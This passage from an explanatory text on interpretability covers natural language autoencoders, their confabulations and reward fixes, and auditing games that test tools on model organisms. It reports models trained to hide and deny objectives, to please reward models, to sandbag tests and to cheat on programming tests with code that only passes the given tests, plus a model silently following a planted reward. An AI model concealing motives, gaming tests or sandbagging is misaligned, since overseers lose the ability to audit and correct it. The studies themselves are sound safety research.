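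Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Rival circuits are more of a problem because they usually make different predictions about some untested input or intervention. If a company tries to stop its model from apologising by disabling only the circuit it knows about, another circuit may produce the apologies instead.

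Researchers can also use that difference to test the rival explanations. In the customer-email example, they can ablate the early circuit, the late circuit, and then both. If removing the early circuit stops the apologies and removing the late one doesn't, the late circuit isn't necessary. If removing either one alone stops them, the two are probably parts of a single mechanism. If the apologies stop only when both are removed, the model probably has two mechanisms that can each produce them, though the late circuit might be a backup that becomes active only when the early one is removed. Researchers can check this by measuring whether the late circuit contributes to the apologies when nothing is ablated.

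## Checking explanations written in ordinary language

Most people can use a circuit or an SAE feature only after someone describes it in words. The description can suggest a false explanation, as the label "cryptographic keys" did for GPT-2's trouble with sentences about keys. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a single activation directly into a short passage of English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In one case they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description mentioned a joke or rhyme about a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". But the description also quoted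 a sentence that appears nowhere in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer". Such inventions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations, are as fluent as the true claims around them.

### How an NLA works

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token and an instruction to describe an activation. The researcher replaces the numbers that represent the placeholder with the suitably scaled activation, and the verbaliser writes a description. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear adjustment. It receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

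Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}-R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is a description $V$ generates, and $R$ is the reconstructor. This is the first term of the SAE objective with text in place of the list of coefficients. As with SAEs, researchers report the result as explained variance.

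Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the model has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activation. After this stage, explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

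The next stage uses reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error can't flow back through a written description to adjust the verbaliser directly. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. Those that lead to closer reconstructions earn a higher reward, and training makes similar descriptions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start. Explained variance rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text even though explained variance increased.

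Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. This standard assumes that text from which an activation can be rebuilt describes what the activation means. But the text could identify the activation without describing its meaning, as a barcode number identifies a book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content.

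### Anthropic's own checks

A researcher can check an NLA's claims about the input by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract such claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

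They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore advise readers to trust themes over details and to give more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. This is sensible advice for filtering out random inventions, but it protects less against systematic errors, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and the same verbaliser describes them all.

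Reconstruction quality was a weak test of whether an individual claim was true. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, and deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and explained variance fell only slightly, so a code that depends on the exact wording is unlikely. False statements could still carry information through their meaning, because a description that names the wrong king will name the same king after translation.

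None of this tests claims about what the model is planning, which are the ones a reader can't get from the input. For the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an intervention:

1. They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, between the two results.
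3. They added this difference to the real activation at the end of the first line, at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the edit was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

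The formula scales the difference to any length the researcher chooses, so a tiny change in the reconstruction can become a large change to the activation. A stricter version replaces the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, at its normal length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

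### An NLA trained on false statements

Claude's guesses could shape the descriptions long after the warm start. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Anthropic's published code. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For instance, when the text advertised a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

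After the warm start, the reconstructor explained 61% of the variance when it was given Claude's honest guesses and 33% when it was given the false ones. Reinforcement learning nearly closed this gap, bringing the figures to 70% and 68%. However, 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% for the NLA that started from false guesses.

"Plausible" here means true of the input text. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 on that basis, so a convincing claim about the wrong king would score zero. It gave partial credit generously and skipped claims it couldn't check. The score doesn't measure whether a claim is true of the network's computation, because nobody had the right answers for that.

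Reinforcement learning removed statements that carried no information. In a companion test, Claude ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbaliser dropped it within 100 training steps. But the plausibility of the normal NLA's claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end, so it made more false claims as its reconstruction improved.

The experimenters suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well. One is that a few true elements account for most of their success. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up. An NLA whose warm start used only the part of each summary about the final token reached 0.67. The forum post *Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this. In its experiments on the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, removing the last paragraph of a description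 did much more damage than removing the first two. *NLA thought anchors*, however, found the first sentence most important, so the pattern may depend on the model or the task.

The other suggestion is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If the verbaliser always writes "Portuguese fishing villages" when the text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can treat the phrase as meaning Latin American crafts.

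The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even its normal NLA was right about the text far less often than the one for Opus 4.6, although different judges scored the two. Larger models seem to confabulate less. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four published NLAs with a single judge. The text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, but 76% for two models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The damage from a false warm start might therefore differ in a larger model. Still, the result shows that two NLAs can have nearly the same explained variance when one is right about the text ten times as often as the other.

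### Which words the reconstructor relies on

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from the published Qwen2.5-7B NLA and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method had only a 28% detection rate for a topic that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seemed to depend on the general subject of the text.

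*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, another forum post, seems to contradict this. Its author trained an NLA on a different Qwen model, and about 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's descriptions had no support in the text. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.219 on average, compared with only 0.072 for replacing the topics and styles.

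The two results are compatible if several details carry overlapping information. Changing one detail would then have little effect, while changing all of them would have a large effect. Similarly, some connections in GPT-2 seemed unimportant until researchers removed two at once. Replacing the quotations may also have changed the text's final word, and that change alone can have a large effect.

Dingeto also built artificial stories from templates, so that every fact in them was known, and trained small NLAs on them. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser used some false words as a code that the reconstructor relied on. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The share of these coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This is direct evidence for the second suggestion,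 though only in a toy setting. Changing the reconstructor is a better test for such codes than paraphrasing, because a paraphrase leaves the false statement in place.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward ignores some of the information in a description. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and the verbaliser correctly writes "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to output a single activation, and right and left average to zero, so its best guess is no better than before. With all activations at length 1, the lowest expected error for a description $z$ is

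$$2-2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}\mid z]\rVert_2$$

This equals 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbaliser earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and asks it to work out what noise was added. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many levels of noise:

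$$R(z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}-\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}(\mathbf{x}_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert_2^2\,d\lambda$$

- $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the noise, and $\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it.
- $\mathbf{x}_\lambda$ is the noisy activation.
- $\lambda$ is the strength of the activation relative to the noise, on a logarithmic scale.

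This score approximates a lower bound on the log-probability of the real activation given the description, apart from a term that is the same for every description. A description therefore scores well if it narrows down the possible activations without excluding the real one.

Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three open models. One language model used only the description to answer questions about the input, such as what its topic or sentiment was. In a separate check, the same model compared every claim in the description with the input.

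| Model | Claims without support, usual reward | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, usual reward | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were as informative and contained fewer false claims, but most of their claims still had no support in the text. The mathematics shows why the new reward credits more information, but not why there were fewer false claims, because a false name can also narrow down the activations if the reconstructor has learned what the name stands for. Lek and colleagues accept that their reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs could have contributed to the result.

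With the usual reward, the share of unsupported claims rose during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. A description can evidently be useful even when it is mostly false. For example, a reader who is told that a text is about "a Korean club at UC Berkeley" can correctly answer that it concerns a university, even if the university was Cornell.

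### More layers and fewer false claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made three changes to an NLA for the small open model Qwen3-8B. First, they gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, although the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. The new NLA was better at noticing a concept they had inserted at layer 12. Second, they added a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens, which mainly helped the NLA date old prose. Third, for the last 50 training steps, they had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones.

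The third change made claims about the input substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to inserted concepts, but Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful decline. Applying this reward throughout training worked badly. For a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented a student group at UC Berkeley. The NLA trained with the reward throughout avoided this error by being vaguer, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

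*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tried a simpler reward, the share of the description's names and numbers that appear in the text. That share rose from 12% to 42% over 800 steps, while explained variance barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The verbaliser's false details are therefore not necessary for good reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing told the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. Training can therefore make the claims a reader can check more accurate without improving the claims about inner state, which are the ones the reader wants the NLA for. Those claims would become more convincing only because the sentences around them are accurate.

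Longer training doesn't reliably help either. The NLA's scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA got worse at dating old prose and at naming a method Qwen could have used to solve a mathematics problem. It also stopped getting better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study in which NLAs didn't help predict how a model would react to changed prompts.

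### Whether the words come from the activation

The verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, and might guess what a description should contain. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older methods of turning activations into text for this problem. The methods had to answer questions such as which currency a country uses, after the target model had read the country's name. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave a language model the name and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1-8B, the baseline and the better method were each right 64% of the time, and the other method 38%. In further experiments where the target and the verbaliser knew different things, the answers often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge.

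Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, but Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence that NLAs do better. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a piece of old prose. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained something that Qwen couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an outside reader could infer at least some of this information from the text. A verbaliser that had learned to infer more from the same clues would also explain why Qwen did better with the descriptions.

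### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction standard. They argue that a description has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, but doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a description with two clauses. The first lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate the state, and the second describes the model as having decided to break bad news gently. The first clause may be enough to identify the activation, while the second describes its role. If the second clause were changed to describe the model as estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

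This account of what the score measures is correct, and the NLA trained on false statements is an extreme case of it. But Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the second kind of clause has no effect on the score. They accept elsewhere that words about an activation's role can change the reconstruction. Their point is that the score counts this change whether or not the words are true.

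Editing experiments provide the best evidence against them. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

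This is more impressive than the rhyme, because "mouse" might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whereas "penalty" doesn't name an odd number, so the model had to connect the edit with its choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld reply that adding the difference may work like adding the line "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. The model would respond to that line whether its original activation held a belief, a copy of the instructions or something else. This is a good reply, and it suggests a control. A researcher could write a sentence about rewards without consulting the NLA, change "reward" to "penalty", and add the difference between the two reconstructions instead. If that works equally well, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn text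 into effective edits, but it doesn't support the description.

The evidence that the model planned its rhyme is stronger when taken as a whole. The NLA's description contained "rabbit" before the model had written it, edits at that token changed the ending, and earlier research with other methods had found the same kind of planning in Haiku 3.5. None of this evidence depends on the reconstruction score.

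Šekrst and Geld also say that independent checks are missing where NLAs would be most useful, such as in finding out whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and that these mentions tended to become less frequent when the evaluations were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

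That objection is right about those experiments, but the claim can still be tested. Researchers could use prompts that look artificial but clearly aren't tests, and prompts that look natural but clearly are. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing a claim about an activation's role and using the difference to steer the model. Anyone with access to the model's activations can run this test, even without knowing what the model really believes, as long as the claim predicts some behaviour.

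### A routine for checking one description

Suppose a researcher runs an NLA on the customer-email model at the first token of a reply. The description reads, "Complaint about a late parcel from Helen. The reply will open with an apology, because the model expects the customer to cancel." The email was about a late parcel, but the customer's name was Hannah.

1. **Check the tool.** The NLA should come from the same model and layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well to retrained versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, could often recover a secret word from the difference between a retrained model's activations and the original's, which is encouraging but a narrower result.
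2. **Separate the claims.** The late parcel and Helen are claims about the input. The apology is a prediction about the output. The expected cancellation is a claim about why the model does something, and needs the most evidence.
3. **Check what the transcript can settle.** "Helen" is false. The researcher should report the share of false claims over many emails, and shouldn't assume that claims about the model's reasons are any more reliable.
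4. **Repeat the description.** Sample it several times, here and at neighbouring tokens. If the cancellation appears only once, drop it. If it keeps appearing, it may still be a habit of the verbaliser.
5. **Withhold the activation.** Give the email to a capable language model and ask for the same sort of description. If that model also mentions cancellation, the NLA's claim may be a guess from the text.
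6. **Change only the claim.** Replace "expects the customer to cancel" with "expects the customer to stay" and rebuild the activation, with the NLA's own reconstructor and with an independent one. If neither result changes, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If only the NLA's own reconstructor responds, the words may be a private code.
7. **Steer the model.** Write down how far apologies should fall, then add the difference from step 6 to the activation. Compare the effect with a random change of equal length, with an edit to "Helen", and with the same edit to a sentence that the researcher wrote without the NLA. A false claim could pass if the edit introduces an expectation that the model never had.
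8. **Test the claim without the NLA.** Use pairs of emails that differ only in whether the customer is likely to cancel. If the model apologises equally often in both, the description is wrong about the reason, however well it reconstructs the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the last step when they investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

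## Testing tools on models whose hidden behaviour is known

Researchers can gather evidence for or against an NLA description of why the customer-email model apologises, such as that it expects the customer to cancel, but they don't have the right answer to compare it with. If they plant a behaviour in a model themselves, they know the answer. For example, they could train a model to apologise whenever a customer threatens to cancel, then see whether a tool helps an investigator who doesn't know about the training discover the behaviour. A model made for this purpose is called a model organism.

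Researchers who plant a hidden behaviour in a model know what they trained it to do and on what data, but not how the network does it. An investigator can therefore describe the behaviour correctly and still give a false account of the circuit that produces it. These tests are most useful for showing whether a tool helps people discover things about a model that they would otherwise have missed.

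### How an auditing game works

An auditing game usually goes like this:

1. One team trains a behaviour into a model, and often also trains the model not to admit to it.
2. The team checks that the model really shows the behaviour.
3. An investigator, either a group of people or an AI agent, gets the model, some tools and a limited budget.
4. The investigator submits a report or a list of guesses, and a judge compares it with what the team planted.
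5. Other investigators play the same game without the tool. The difference in success rates measures what the tool contributed.

In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Later that year, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify them. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with AI agents, which can start afresh every time.

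### Finding a hidden motive with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on a model designed by Marks and colleagues, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to please reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits by showing that it knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

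The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that it won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the misaligned model's training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. SAEs didn't help. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

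This is an improvement, but the agent still lost at least 85% of its games. It also had help that an ordinary auditor wouldn't have, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular habits but never reward models. When the agent could search the documents used in the first stage of training, it did well without the NLA, and adding the NLA didn't help. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

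Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence and may also have raised their scores a little.

It is also unclear where the information in the descriptions came from. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it too had learned about the fictional paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this knowledge. The result would be useful to an auditor either way, but a researcher who claims that the NLA read the motive from the activations has to rule out the possibility that the activations conveyed only "chocolate in a recipe" and the verbaliser supplied the rest. One way to check would be to start the verbaliser from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 and see whether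 it still mentions reward models.

### Whether a plain question would have worked

A white-box tool can succeed in an auditing game by getting the model to reveal something it would have revealed if the investigator had simply asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a test that lets them control how much a model reveals.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' scenarios, a model decides whether to buy a car. It reads a description with ten fields, including brand, colour, year, miles per gallon and price, and answers yes or no. They trained each model to follow a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A two-field rule might be to buy used cars that cost less than $60,000 and new cars that cost more than $50,000. Because the rules are arbitrary, common sense doesn't help an investigator guess them.

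Each model also belonged to one of three groups:

- Models in the first group learned only to answer yes or no.
- Models in the second group also gave a faithful explanation, such as "yes, because the car is used and costs less than $60,000".
- Models in the third group gave a misleading explanation, based on fields that played no part in the real rule, such as colour and number of seats.

The 720 models, all based on Gemma-2-2B, covered three groups, four tree sizes (numbers of fields) and three scenarios, with 20 models for each combination. Each had to follow its rule correctly on more than 95% of new inputs.

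The investigator saw ten cars with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten cars. GPT-5.1 used this to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cars. The score was how often the resulting predictions matched the model's decisions. To test plain questioning, Zhong and colleagues began the model's answer with its decision and the word "because", let the model continue, and gave the continuation to the investigator.

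| Given in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

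Each average has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The "faithful" column shows the effect of the confounder. Relevance patching raised accuracy there by 6.4 points, its largest gain in the table. That would have impressed a researcher who compared it only with the ten examples, but asking the model to explain itself raised accuracy by 8.8 points.

When the model's explanation was missing or misleading, only the two gradient-based methods did reliably better than the ten examples alone, by roughly 3 to 5 points. These methods helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead.

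Accuracy understates how much the gradient methods revealed, because an investigator can identify the right fields and still get the cut-off prices or years wrong. Zhong and colleagues also scored the fields named in each rule, penalising both missing fields and wrong ones. When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. The gap grew to about 23 points for rules with three or four fields, although no method predicted the decisions of the four-field models much better than guessing.

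### Why most of the tools didn't help

Every description of a car mentions its brand, so the network represents the brand whether or not its rule uses it. A tool that lists what an activation contains will find "brand" in either case. A gradient method measures something else. Let $\Delta$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". For each token, with embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, the method computes

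$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}\right\rVert_2$$

and adds up the results over the tokens that belong to a field. If a small change to the brand's embedding wouldn't affect the decision, the brand gets a score near zero, however clearly the network represents it. Relevance patching does the same kind of calculation with modified rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

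Zhong and colleagues checked this account on 80 of the car models. They turned each tool's output into a score for every two-valued field, such as colour or brand, and measured what explained the variance in the scores. For relevance patching, 56% of the variance depended on whether the field was part of the rule, and only 3% on which field it was. For the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers directly into scores for words, the figures were 2% and 47%. A field such as brand therefore tended to get a similar logit lens score in every model, whether or not it was part of the model's rule.

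The SAE scores did no better than chance at separating fields in the rule from other fields. A version that ranked SAE features by their gradients also failed. The SAEs were published ones for Gemma, so they may have lacked features for what the extra training added.

This explanation fits circuit tracing less well, because that method follows how features influence one another and should therefore detect a field's role. Its output was so long that Zhong and colleagues had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.1 may have failed to find the useful part, or the cut may have removed it. The result is stronger evidence against giving an agent circuit tracing in this form than against the method itself.

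Changing how the investigator used the other tools didn't make them much more helpful. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The agent discarded its attempts with SAE features, attention weights and several other sources, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

### How much a tool can add

The elicitation confounder also has a mathematical form. Let $X$ be a new car and $Y$ the model's decision about it. The investigator has the ten examples, $D$, the model's own explanation, $V$, and the tool's output, $W$. Write $\text{Acc}^\star$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Zhong and colleagues prove that

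$$\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The conditional mutual information under the root measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the description of the new car. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.693 nats. If the model's explanation already gives the complete rule, the decision is already certain, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can help.

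Suppose a tool provides 0.005 nats. The most it can add is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.005} = \sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The proof starts from the fact that a tool can improve the best guess only by changing the probability of "yes". The accuracy gained is at most the average size of that change, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the change in terms of the information that caused it.

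The limit is sometimes almost exact. If an investigator thinks yes and no are equally likely, and the tool moves the probability of yes to either 55% or 45%, the tool has provided 0.005 nats of information and raised accuracy from 50% to 55%. In other cases the limit is well above the actual gain. If the probability of yes starts at 90% and the tool moves it to either 85% or 95%, the tool has provided about 0.0145 nats, and the limit allows a gain of up to 8.5 percentage points. But the investigator's best guess is yes either way, so accuracy does not improve.

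A gain of 5 points requires less than 1% as much information per decision as the result of a coin toss provides, so it does not show that a tool has revealed most of the rule.

The theorem is about the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 isn't. A real investigator can gain more than the limit if the tool helps it notice something it had overlooked in the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generated decision trees, kept those that fitted the examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, where it practically equalled relevance patching, the best white-box tool. The program had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

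### AuditBench

Pando's rules are much more clear-cut than the behaviour an auditor would worry about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted a more realistic set of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

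Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them further to stop. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid, and it worked better. Using both planting methods and both methods of further training for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

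The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A language model counted the game as won if any of the guesses was right. The agent played 16 games for each model and set-up.

With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of its games. The three best tools were all black-box tools with a helper, another language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies together. The agent won 58.0% of its games with the most successful tool, which had the model continue raw text outside the chat format. It won 53.2% with the second, which had the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the third, which supplied the first words of the model's answer. Without the helper, none of these three tools did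 better than chat alone. The agent often didn't use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the games where that tool was available.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, and whether the white-box tools helped at all depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
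|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | Good and revealing answers | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Good answers only | About the same |
| Conversations | Good and revealing answers | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all tools, the agent won 51.3% of games against the models in the first row and 22.2% against those in the last row. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points against that last group.

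The helper's advantage also came mostly from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper won 86.6% and 82.6% of games against the two groups of models trained this way. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have won only about 31% against the two groups trained on conversations, no better than chat did on the easier of them. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will sometimes write another such document when it continues raw text. A model that developed a bad behaviour by accident probably wouldn't have been trained on thousands of descriptions of it. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against assuming that white-box tools are superior, but weaker evidence that text completion would be the best tool for a real audit.

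#### When a useful clue doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right clue without improving the agent's results. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

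In other cases a clue did help. With chat alone, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 games. SAE features about regulation and criticism of government raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14.

#### What the score leaves out

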